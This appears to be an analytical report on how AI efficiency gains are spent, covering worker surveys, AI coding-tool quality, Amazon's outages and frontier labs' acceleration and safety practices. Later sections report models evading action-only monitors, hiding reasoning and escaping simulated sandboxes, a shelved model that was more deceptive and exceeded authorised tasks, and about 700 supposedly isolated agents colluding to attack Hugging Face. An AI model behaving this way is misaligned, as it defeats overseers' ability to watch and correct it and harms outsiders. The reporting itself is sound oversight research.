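Researchers can ask people who use AI at work how they spend the time it saves, which they can't do with the Victorian railway managers who adopted air brakes. They can also check some of the answers against official records.

### More tasks, little rest

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations where AI chatbots seemed most useful, including software development, accounting, marketing and teaching. Denmark's statistics office linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours.

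About three-quarters of the chatbot users said the tools saved them time. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate an average saving of about 3% of working hours, or some 70 minutes in a 40-hour week, based on how often people used the tools and how much time they said they saved. Teachers saved 0.7% and marketing professionals 6.1%.

Of the users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks and 29% did more of the task that had become quicker. Only 7% took longer or more frequent breaks, and 6% had more leisure. People could give more than one answer, so these are shares of people, not of the time saved. The answers are consistent with official records, in which users' hours didn't change compared with those of similar non-users. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. If users had cut their work hours by all the time they saved, their hours would have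 fallen by about 3%.

"Other tasks" could include careful ones. Between 8% and 17% of users, depending on whether their employer promoted chatbots, had taken on new kinds of work because of them. Checking AI output and making sure its use followed the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. Most of this work probably doesn't add a safety margin. A lawyer who checks a contract drafted by a chatbot is dealing with a risk the chatbot created, and the contract may end up no more reliable than one the lawyer wrote alone. Many teachers said their new work was detecting homework written by AI.

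Better evidence of care is that 53% of users thought the quality of their work had improved, although they were judging themselves. What employers did also seems to matter. Compliance tasks were especially common among workers whose employers had trained them to use chatbots, while drafting and brainstorming were more common where employers only encouraged chatbot use. But employers that offered training may already have been more careful.

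*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans in jobs exposed to AI worked longer. The study used one-day time diaries from about 124,000 people outside the technology sector, filled in between 2004 and 2023. It estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, being in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, rather than a quarter, was associated with an extra 3.75 hours of work a week. Leisure fell, mainly time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling.

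That increase is suspiciously large. It is more than a tenth of the average working week in the data and appeared within about a year, while the Danish users reported saving only 3% of their time. The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so something else that affected desk jobs in 2023 may explain part of the increase. The Danish study also compares users with non-users in exposed occupations, whereas the American one compares occupations. But neither study provides evidence that workers spent much of the saved time resting.

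Competition between firms isn't the only possible cause of longer hours. Jiang and colleagues also looked at jobs that people could do from home, and found that after 2020 employees worked about 2.2 hours a week more in the jobs where AI made monitoring easier. The self-employed, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such increase.

### Speed and quality in software

Neither study provides much evidence of how well people did the extra work. Software provides better evidence because the code shows both how much people wrote and how many problems it contains.

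Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. It identifies the adopters from the configuration files Cursor leaves behind. The paper uses difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups changed over the same months. For example, if the number of problems rose from 100 to 150 in projects that adopted Cursor and from 100 to 115 in the others, the method would attribute to Cursor only the gap between 150 and 115, an increase of about 30%.

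In the first month, adopters added between three and five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. By the third month there was no detectable gain. The problems lasted longer:

| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% | Yes, but concentrated in the first two months |
| Separate sets of changes per month | +3% | No |
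| Warnings of possible bugs, security flaws and maintenance problems | +30% | Yes |
| Complexity (how hard the code is to understand) | +42% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | No |

Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. Once He and colleagues controlled for codebase size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. On warnings, these projects resemble the invented developer that kept 4 weeks of testing and released every 12 weeks. Their developers wrote more code with about the same care per line, so total problems rose, and they evidently didn't use the time they saved to clear the backlog.

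He and colleagues estimate that complicated code and unresolved warnings slow later work, which would explain why the early speed didn't last. But by their figures, complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel the whole gain. They suspect that many developers also got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects did add code faster in months when developers were still adjusting Cursor's settings, a sign that they were still using it.

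The results may not carry over to companies. Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, and many firms insist on reviews and automated tests that volunteers skip. Warnings are also only possible faults, and coding tools have improved a lot since the data end in August 2025. But many open-source projects have no revenue to lose to a competitor, and they still got more code and more problems, so competition may not be the only reason easier coding leads to more code.

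Commercial teams are better represented in the surveys by DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the results, though no obvious interest in reporting problems. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that DORA's 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals, and that 90% of them used AI at work, typically for two hours a day.

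DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) finds that teams that use more AI now deliver software faster, after delivering it more slowly the year before. But their software is less stable, as it was the year before. DORA measures instability by the share of releases that fail or need unplanned fixes, so the increase isn't just a by-product of releasing more often. The average release seems to have got worse, unlike warnings per line in the Cursor study.

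Google Cloud's (2025) explanation is that a team that makes more changes without strong automated tests and quick feedback will break things more often. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster, "and then stability kind of comes second". He didn't say whether the pressure comes from rivals, customers or managers.

If a failed release takes ten minutes to reverse, a team may reasonably accept slightly more failures in order to release twice as often. In a passage quoted by RedMonk (2025), DORA estimates that people who use more AI also report better performance by their organisations. The survey can't show whether teams made this trade-off, because the same people reported both their AI use and their results, and teams that were already in a hurry may have adopted AI more eagerly.

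Some of the gain may never reach customers. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that, in the company's own data from software teams, AI assistants were associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged code changes, but no improvement in how quickly organisations delivered software. Code changes per completed task therefore rose by more than 60%, which could mean that developers split their work into smaller pieces or had to redo more of it.

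CircleCI, which sells automated testing, has newer figures. Throughput on its systems rose by an average of 59% in a year, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, but almost all of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. Both companies sell remedies for slow delivery, so their figures deserve some scepticism. But the pattern is what Amdahl's law predicts when coding speeds up and review doesn't. At many firms, the time programmers saved has probably led to a longer queue of code waiting for review, rather than more speed or caution.

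### Amazon after its outages

Amazon is the best-documented case of a company that slowed down, although it disputes much of what newspapers reported about the reasons.

The first dispute was about an interruption in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times linked it to Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro. Amazon told GeekWire that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning an error in access permissions, and that any tool or person could have set off the same problem. It also said that no customer had asked about the interruption. Amazon still added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

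A more visible failure followed in March 2026, when Amazon shoppers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 of them reported problems to an outage tracker (Rogelberg, *'Proceed with caution'*, 2026). The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, Fortune (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times.

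The main claim was that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon says this is false, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an out-of-date internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the error spread further than it should have. Amazon says it has updated its guidance to engineers.

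The evidence for a broader slowdown is stronger. Several outlets citing internal documents reported that Amazon imposed a 90-day "code safety reset", according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. It applied to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. In a document quoted by NDTV, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called the measures "controlled friction". NDTV also reported that AI had let engineers ship more code than Amazon's usual review process could comfortably handle.

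It seems fair to conclude that Amazon tightened its checks in 2026, but not that it imposed a special rule on work done with AI. Its reasons resemble those of the airlines and the new owners of nuclear plants. When its online store goes down, Amazon loses sales within minutes and customers can go elsewhere, so competition gives it a reason to be careful. It also added checks only where failures cost it most. But it added these checks after the outages and described them as temporary.

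One company's response is weak evidence of how others respond, especially since a firm that quietly used AI to write more tests probably wouldn't make the news. None of the surveys establishes how much of the saved time companies spend on extra tests or on fixing security flaws sooner, which would be the most direct evidence that they use the time to be more cautious.

### Did rivals cause it?

Nearly all of this evidence compares people, teams or projects that use AI with others that don't. These comparisons can show what happened to an efficiency gain, but not whether the firm would have used it differently with fewer competitors.

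A proper test would need firms in both more and less competitive markets, some with AI and some without, and a measure of caution as well as speed. Suppose researchers recorded the hours of testing per release and found this:

| Invented firms | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many close rivals, uses AI | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Many close rivals, no AI | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Few close rivals, uses AI | 10 | 13 | +3 |
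| Few close rivals, no AI | 10 | 11 | +1 |

After subtracting the change at firms without AI, AI cuts testing by 1 hour where rivals are close and adds 2 hours where they aren't. Competition would then account for a 3-hour difference per release. A study that covered only the first two rows would find that AI led to less testing, and might wrongly blame either AI alone or competition.

Even this design could miss part of the effect, because firms without AI may hurry when their rivals have it, as the firm without cheaper research did in the patent race example. Subtracting their change would then subtract some of the effect too. Markets with few rivals also differ in other ways, such as how strictly the government regulates them. The most convincing version would use an outside event that changed the number of competitors but not the technology, as the sale of American nuclear plants exposed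 some reactors to the market and not others.

The Danish survey provides weak evidence that firms had some choice about chatbots. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it only allowed them to, and 6% said it forbade them to. Among workers in the same occupation, the firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement. If competition had left firms no choice, similar firms should have made more similar decisions. But Humlum and Vestergaard didn't measure how competitive each firm's market was, and a firm may not lose much by ignoring a tool that saves 3% of working time.

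Jiang and colleagues compare markets, though they measure working hours and not safety. Across their whole sample, people worked about 2.8 hours a week more in occupations where AI mostly complements human work than in those where it mostly replaces it (again comparing the 25th and 75th percentiles of the ranking). They then checked whether this gap was smaller in industries where firms had more power over their customers, measured by how far sales were concentrated in a few firms and by how different the firms' products were. The gap was 0.6 hours smaller on one measure, which was not statistically significant, and 1.55 hours smaller on the other, which was.

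That is some evidence that competition for customers affects what happens to AI's gains, but it doesn't necessarily mean that firms were racing. Jiang and colleagues favour the explanation that a firm with little competition keeps more of the gain and shares some of it with its staff, who can then afford to work less. In a competitive market, customers get most of the benefit through lower prices and better products. Longer hours also don't imply less caution, because an engineer who stays late might be running tests. The measures of market power are rough too, since they come from listed companies and describe broad industries instead of survey respondents' own firms.

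Competition for staff had the opposite effect. Where employers had to compete hardest for workers, the gap in hours was 0.75 to 2.9 hours a week smaller, depending on the measure. An employer whose staff can easily leave is less able to turn every saved hour into more work, even if it has many rivals for its customers.

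## What are frontier AI labs doing with their own efficiency gains?

Every frontier lab relies heavily on AI, so researchers can't compare labs that use it with labs that don't, as they did with Danish workplaces and open-source projects. The best available comparison is between a lab and its own past. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, but it presents itself as an unusually careful company, so its rivals may behave differently.

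### How much faster are the labs?

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

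The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

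Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's timeline includes models Anthropic never released. It dates them by when most of the company's employees could use them. This makes the timeline a better measure of speed than a list of release dates, because a lab that holds back a product can keep developing the next one.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds an earlier acceleration of about 90% in April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline begins. The two estimates don't cover quite the same models, since Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company, but if they did, progress would now be about 3.6 times as fast as in the two years before April 2024. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

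METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Competition therefore undermines caution here even if no lab skips a test, because outsiders know less about how quickly the technology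 is moving. But publishing the details might have sped up every other lab, so a company that wanted a slower race could also have kept them secret.

Anthropic staff report a much larger gain than METR does. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in the company's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, the average in informal polls on the company's internal chat was about 12 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned even the first figure, at least if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

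*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a very large efficiency gain for researchers could only double the pace of model progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capabilities depend on training compute and on algorithms that make better use of it. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

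Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises it to roughly ten because good ideas become harder to find.

On Cotra's account, researchers can work 12 times as fast while models improve only twice as fast, mostly because researchers are waiting for experiments to run. If so, the gap doesn't show that labs are putting the difference into caution. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more. Many of those experiments will fail.

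OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model predicts text before the further training that turns it into an assistant. Lower loss is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve and discussed whether labs could use loss to limit their pace. METR used OpenAI's data to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

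OpenAI's seven can't be compared directly with Anthropic's two. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and the same fall in loss may not bring the same increase in ability at every level. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. But both measures point to a large acceleration at about the same time, which makes it less likely that either result comes only from how it was measured.

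### What does Anthropic do with the gain?

In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a snapshot of its own work. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents and intervene, and how it allocates compute.

A Korean developer forum reported in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Leading the work is a more demanding standard than doing it. If a researcher chooses the experiment and Claude writes the program, Claude has written all the code without leading the project. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

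Some of the extra work improves safety or reliability. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without AI the company would probably have left the errors unfixed.

Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open problem in safety research, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

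In the model by Jensen and colleagues, results like this would make safety research more productive, which could offset more efficient capability research. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Much safety research can't be scored reliably, so AI may still help capability research more than safety research.

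Anthropic's staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, which could mean better work or less attentive supervision. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. But even a large improvement in quality can leave more to check. If defects per line halved while engineers merged eight times as much code, there would be four times as many defects to find.

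METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that in three weeks they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Tests like this are a better measure of the quality of oversight than the share of agent actions a company monitors, because a monitor that covers every action is of little use if an agent can get round it.

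The only figure Anthropic has given for safety's share of its compute is 6% of research compute in one week of July. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. It's unclear why. Anthropic has said it wants outside evaluators to monitor measures like these, so a later check may still happen.

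OpenAI's closest equivalent is its 2023 promise to give a team working on the control of superintelligent AI 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that, citing people familiar with its work. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of OpenAI's compute would have shrunk as the company bought more chips, because the 20% was based on what it had in 2023.

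Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of how much compute Google DeepMind and the other two companies each use for research and for serving their models. These categories don't separate safety research from other research. A fair comparison would need every lab to define safety work the same way, which is difficult because one project can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

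### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with the o3 model. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

A lab's testing time could in principle fall because its tools have improved. But testers with one week instead of six months would have to work about 26 times as fast to do the same testing. One of the GPT-4 testers also told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. Automation can run more tests per hour, but it doesn't necessarily replace the weeks people need to notice something they weren't looking for.

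METR had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model was released (METR, 2026). It ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Ten business days is short for an outside evaluation, but it excludes Anthropic's own testing, so it can't show whether total testing time has gone up or down since 2025.

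Some labs' safety policies also take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, reasoning that the company's own contribution to the risk would be small in that situation.

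The firm in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model reasons similarly, expecting the disaster to be just as likely whether or not it takes part. This reasoning is somewhat persuasive if one reckless release makes everyone else's precautions pointless. Whether such clauses could start a downward spiral depends on the last condition, that OpenAI must always remain more protective than its rival. If the rival has the same rule, the two can't keep undercutting each other. But each lab judges its own safeguards, so both can loosen them if each thinks its own are stronger.

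The clauses suggest that labs expect competitive pressure, but not that they have given in to it. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, comes closer to showing that a lab has. Earlier versions committed the company to holding back models above certain capability levels until specified safeguards were in place. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest measures are now in the second group. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

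Anthropic's other stated reasons were that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without government help. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, which have given METR something to review. But a binding promise to stop matters most when it is hardest to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached.

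Time also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Patent race models would predict this, since a firm with a clear lead can wait without falling behind. But the same models suggest that the race is fiercest when two labs are level, and neither lab would then meet the first condition.

### Can the checks keep up?

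The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2026 that these models are becoming harder to oversee. One of the most useful safety methods now available is reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. AISI's report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are also better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, and recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions.

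Faster research could make this worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November 2026 study from OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Those improvements have sped up a lot at OpenAI since early 2026. In Jensen's terms, this looks like a positive *θ*, meaning that the same amount of safety work achieves less as performance improves. The link may not always hold, and a lab could try to train models to keep their reasoning visible. AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

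AISI had given related warnings before. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to map how oversight might get worse, and its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes that gap as growing fast. AISI runs research programmes to close the gap, so it has some interest in describing the gap as large. Its experimental results are better evidence than its general statement that the gap is growing fast.

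There is also evidence that protection is improving. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets round a model's safety rules in general, but needed several hours with a later generation of models, about 40 times as long. They still broke every system they tested. These results concern protection against people who misuse a model, which labs can practise and measure. They offer little reassurance about a model that acts on its own.

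Labs also have trouble measuring their own speed. Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra describes it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, according to Benzinga (2026), because its models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to show further improvement.

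The private version of the report was even less certain. According to Brinsa, it described exceeding a factor of two as plausible, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's share offering documents, filed around the start of November, said only that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it already had.

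METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so the argument is about the warning system. METR (2026) had also agreed with the previous report that the February models posed very little risk from automated research, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

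Delays in warnings matter more when research is faster. METR's review appeared almost four months after 15 July. In that time, a lab working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in more than seven months.

### Did the delays slow development?

But labs have also held back models that they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic says the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. On 9 June the company put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

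The restriction gave defenders about two months and must have cost Anthropic revenue, but it is much weaker evidence that the company slowed its research. The staff who reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview did so in March, before the restricted release, and they kept access to the model when most customers had none. A restricted release can also leave more compute for research, because serving fewer users takes fewer chips.

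OpenAI went further and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters, which reported the decision in September, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

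GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, though, only about a month after the planned release of the model it replaced. OpenAI may well have spent research time fixing the problems, which would have slowed other work. But its development clearly didn't stop, and a lab can skip one model and still reach the next level of capability on almost the same date.

The commercial motive also differs between the two cases. Businesses that give an agent access to their files have reason to avoid one that deceives them and exceeds their instructions, so OpenAI's caution about GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a way to keep customers, like an airline's caution about crashes. Most of the possible victims of Mythos Preview were people whose software an attacker might break into, including many who had never dealt with Anthropic. Restricting the model protected them at Anthropic's own expense, so it is better evidence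 that a lab can afford some caution about harm to outsiders.

OpenAI's partial pause followed an accident, so like Amazon's extra checks, it came after the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A pause after such an event is the most likely kind to slow development itself, because the agents a lab has to stop may be doing its research. But during a partial pause, the lab can move staff and chips to whatever work it still allows.

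Competition may sometimes encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to keep up. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that competition for staff can restrain an employer. However, this pressure works only for practices that candidates can see, and Amodei's evidence is his own account, and as a chief executive he has a strategy to defend.

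Amodei acknowledges the strategy's main difficulty, which is that it works best for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. METR's estimate suggests that those sacrifices did not stop the company from doubling its pace.

### Which claims can the data test?

Labs probably aren't doing less safety work overall than before, but they may be testing each model less. At OpenAI, the time testers get with each model before release seems to have fallen sharply by 2025. Other kinds of safety work have grown. Labs now publish longer risk assessments, AI reviews their code, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where evaluators have since begun working with access like that of employees. A White House accord encourages similar access at other labs. Labs could settle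 most of this question by publishing, for every release, how many days and people they devoted to testing it.

The safety share, however, comes from a single week, so it can't show a trend. The share can also move in the opposite direction from the amount of safety work. Suppose safety had 9% of a lab's research compute last year and has 6% now, while the total has tripled. Its share has fallen by a third, yet safety researchers have twice as much compute. Both the share and the amount are needed to tell whether competition is squeezing safety out, and so far neither has been measured a second time.

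The public record best supports the third version of the claim, that danger is growing faster than the work to contain it. AISI's results on monitoring, Anthropic's saturated tests and the argument over its threshold all support this version, while the 40-fold improvement in resistance to jailbreaks is the best evidence against it. But these measurements track different things in different units, so hours of resistance to jailbreaks can't be weighed against a decline in visible reasoning to get a net change in safety. The data can show that particular safeguards are weakening, but not yet how much the total risk has changed.

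None of these measures separates the effect of competition from other motives either. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. A company growing that quickly has plenty of reason to hurry even without rivals. Chan and Huamani point out that Amodei called on the industry to slow down while METR was studying Anthropic's acceleration and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A lab would behave this way whether it was forced to race by rivals or drawn by the potential rewards.

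Anthropic's measurements could eventually help distinguish between these explanations. The company says it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated their pace. If labs did so and Anthropic's safety share then rose, with no change in the law or in its models to explain the rise, that would be good evidence that competition had been holding the share down. If the share stayed at 6%, competition would be a much less convincing explanation for it.

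## What could turn efficiency gains into caution?

Coordinating the labs' pace is only one of several remedies, and they affect a lab's decision in different ways. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. The threshold is that high because delay hurts the lab's chances of commercial leadership and because the lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. Changing either factor would lower the threshold considerably, but only a remedy that changes both would lower it to the 0.25% that applies under a common rule.

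| Change | Hurdle for one more month of delay | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 7.6% for its rivals | 57% |
| Each lab counts all the harm its research does to the others | 2.75% | 33% |
| A common rule sets every lab's pace | 0.25% | 6% |
| Every lab publishes its findings at once | 0.25% | 6% |

The 7.6% comes from putting the labs' arrival dates into the model's formulas. Since the 75% is an assumption, the order of the rows is more informative than the numbers in them.

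### One lab slows down

Suppose one lab cuts its research share from 50% of its compute to the 0.06% that the common rule would set. Its two rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of disaster falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. A milder cut does about as well by this measure, since a lab that cuts its share to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction that a common limit of 10% would.

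Most of the benefit comes from the slow lab's own research becoming less dangerous. The model's hazard equation gives a 61% chance of disaster if the rivals don't react, so their reaction accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

The reaction is small because two effects nearly cancel out. With one lab out of contention, each of the others wins the prize about half the time. A month of delay now lowers a rival's chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points, up from 1.7, which gives it more reason to hurry. But the rival also expects to earn more, so it has more to lose in a disaster, and the lower chance of winning reduces its expected earnings by a smaller fraction (2.3% instead of 2.5%).

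Gan shows that when one of three labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. The model's baseline puts the prize exactly at that threshold, so it gives little reason to be confident that rivals would slow down too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, they find that if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and that every company can end up better off.

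The invented race with limited resources, in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, shows how this could work. With two firms and the larger amount of resources, each firm puts 21.4% into speed. The table shows what happens if one firm commits to a smaller share and the other then chooses its best response.

| Committed firm's share for speed | Rival's share for speed | Chance of disaster | Value to committed firm | Value to rival |
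|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.4% (no commitment) | 21.4% | 21.4% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 17% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 15.2 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 18.1% | 15.2% | 12.4 | 27.7 |

If one firm commits to being slower and safer, it is less likely to end the race soon or cause a disaster. This makes its rival's position more valuable, so the rival has less reason to hurry. A modest commitment leaves the cautious firm at least as well off as making none, while a large one makes the race safer still but leaves that firm worse off. The rival gains more than the cautious firm in both cases, so each firm would prefer the other to commit.

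The two models therefore disagree less than they seem to. Rivals may ease off when one lab slows down, but by much less than that lab did. They also have to believe that the lab is slowing down, which is harder since Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back models in February 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in a government-sponsored AI project designed for safety, which could encourage private firms to be more careful. Such a project might be more credible than a company's promise because it wouldn't have to satisfy investors, although a government worried about foreign rivals could also change its mind.

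### The call to pace the frontier

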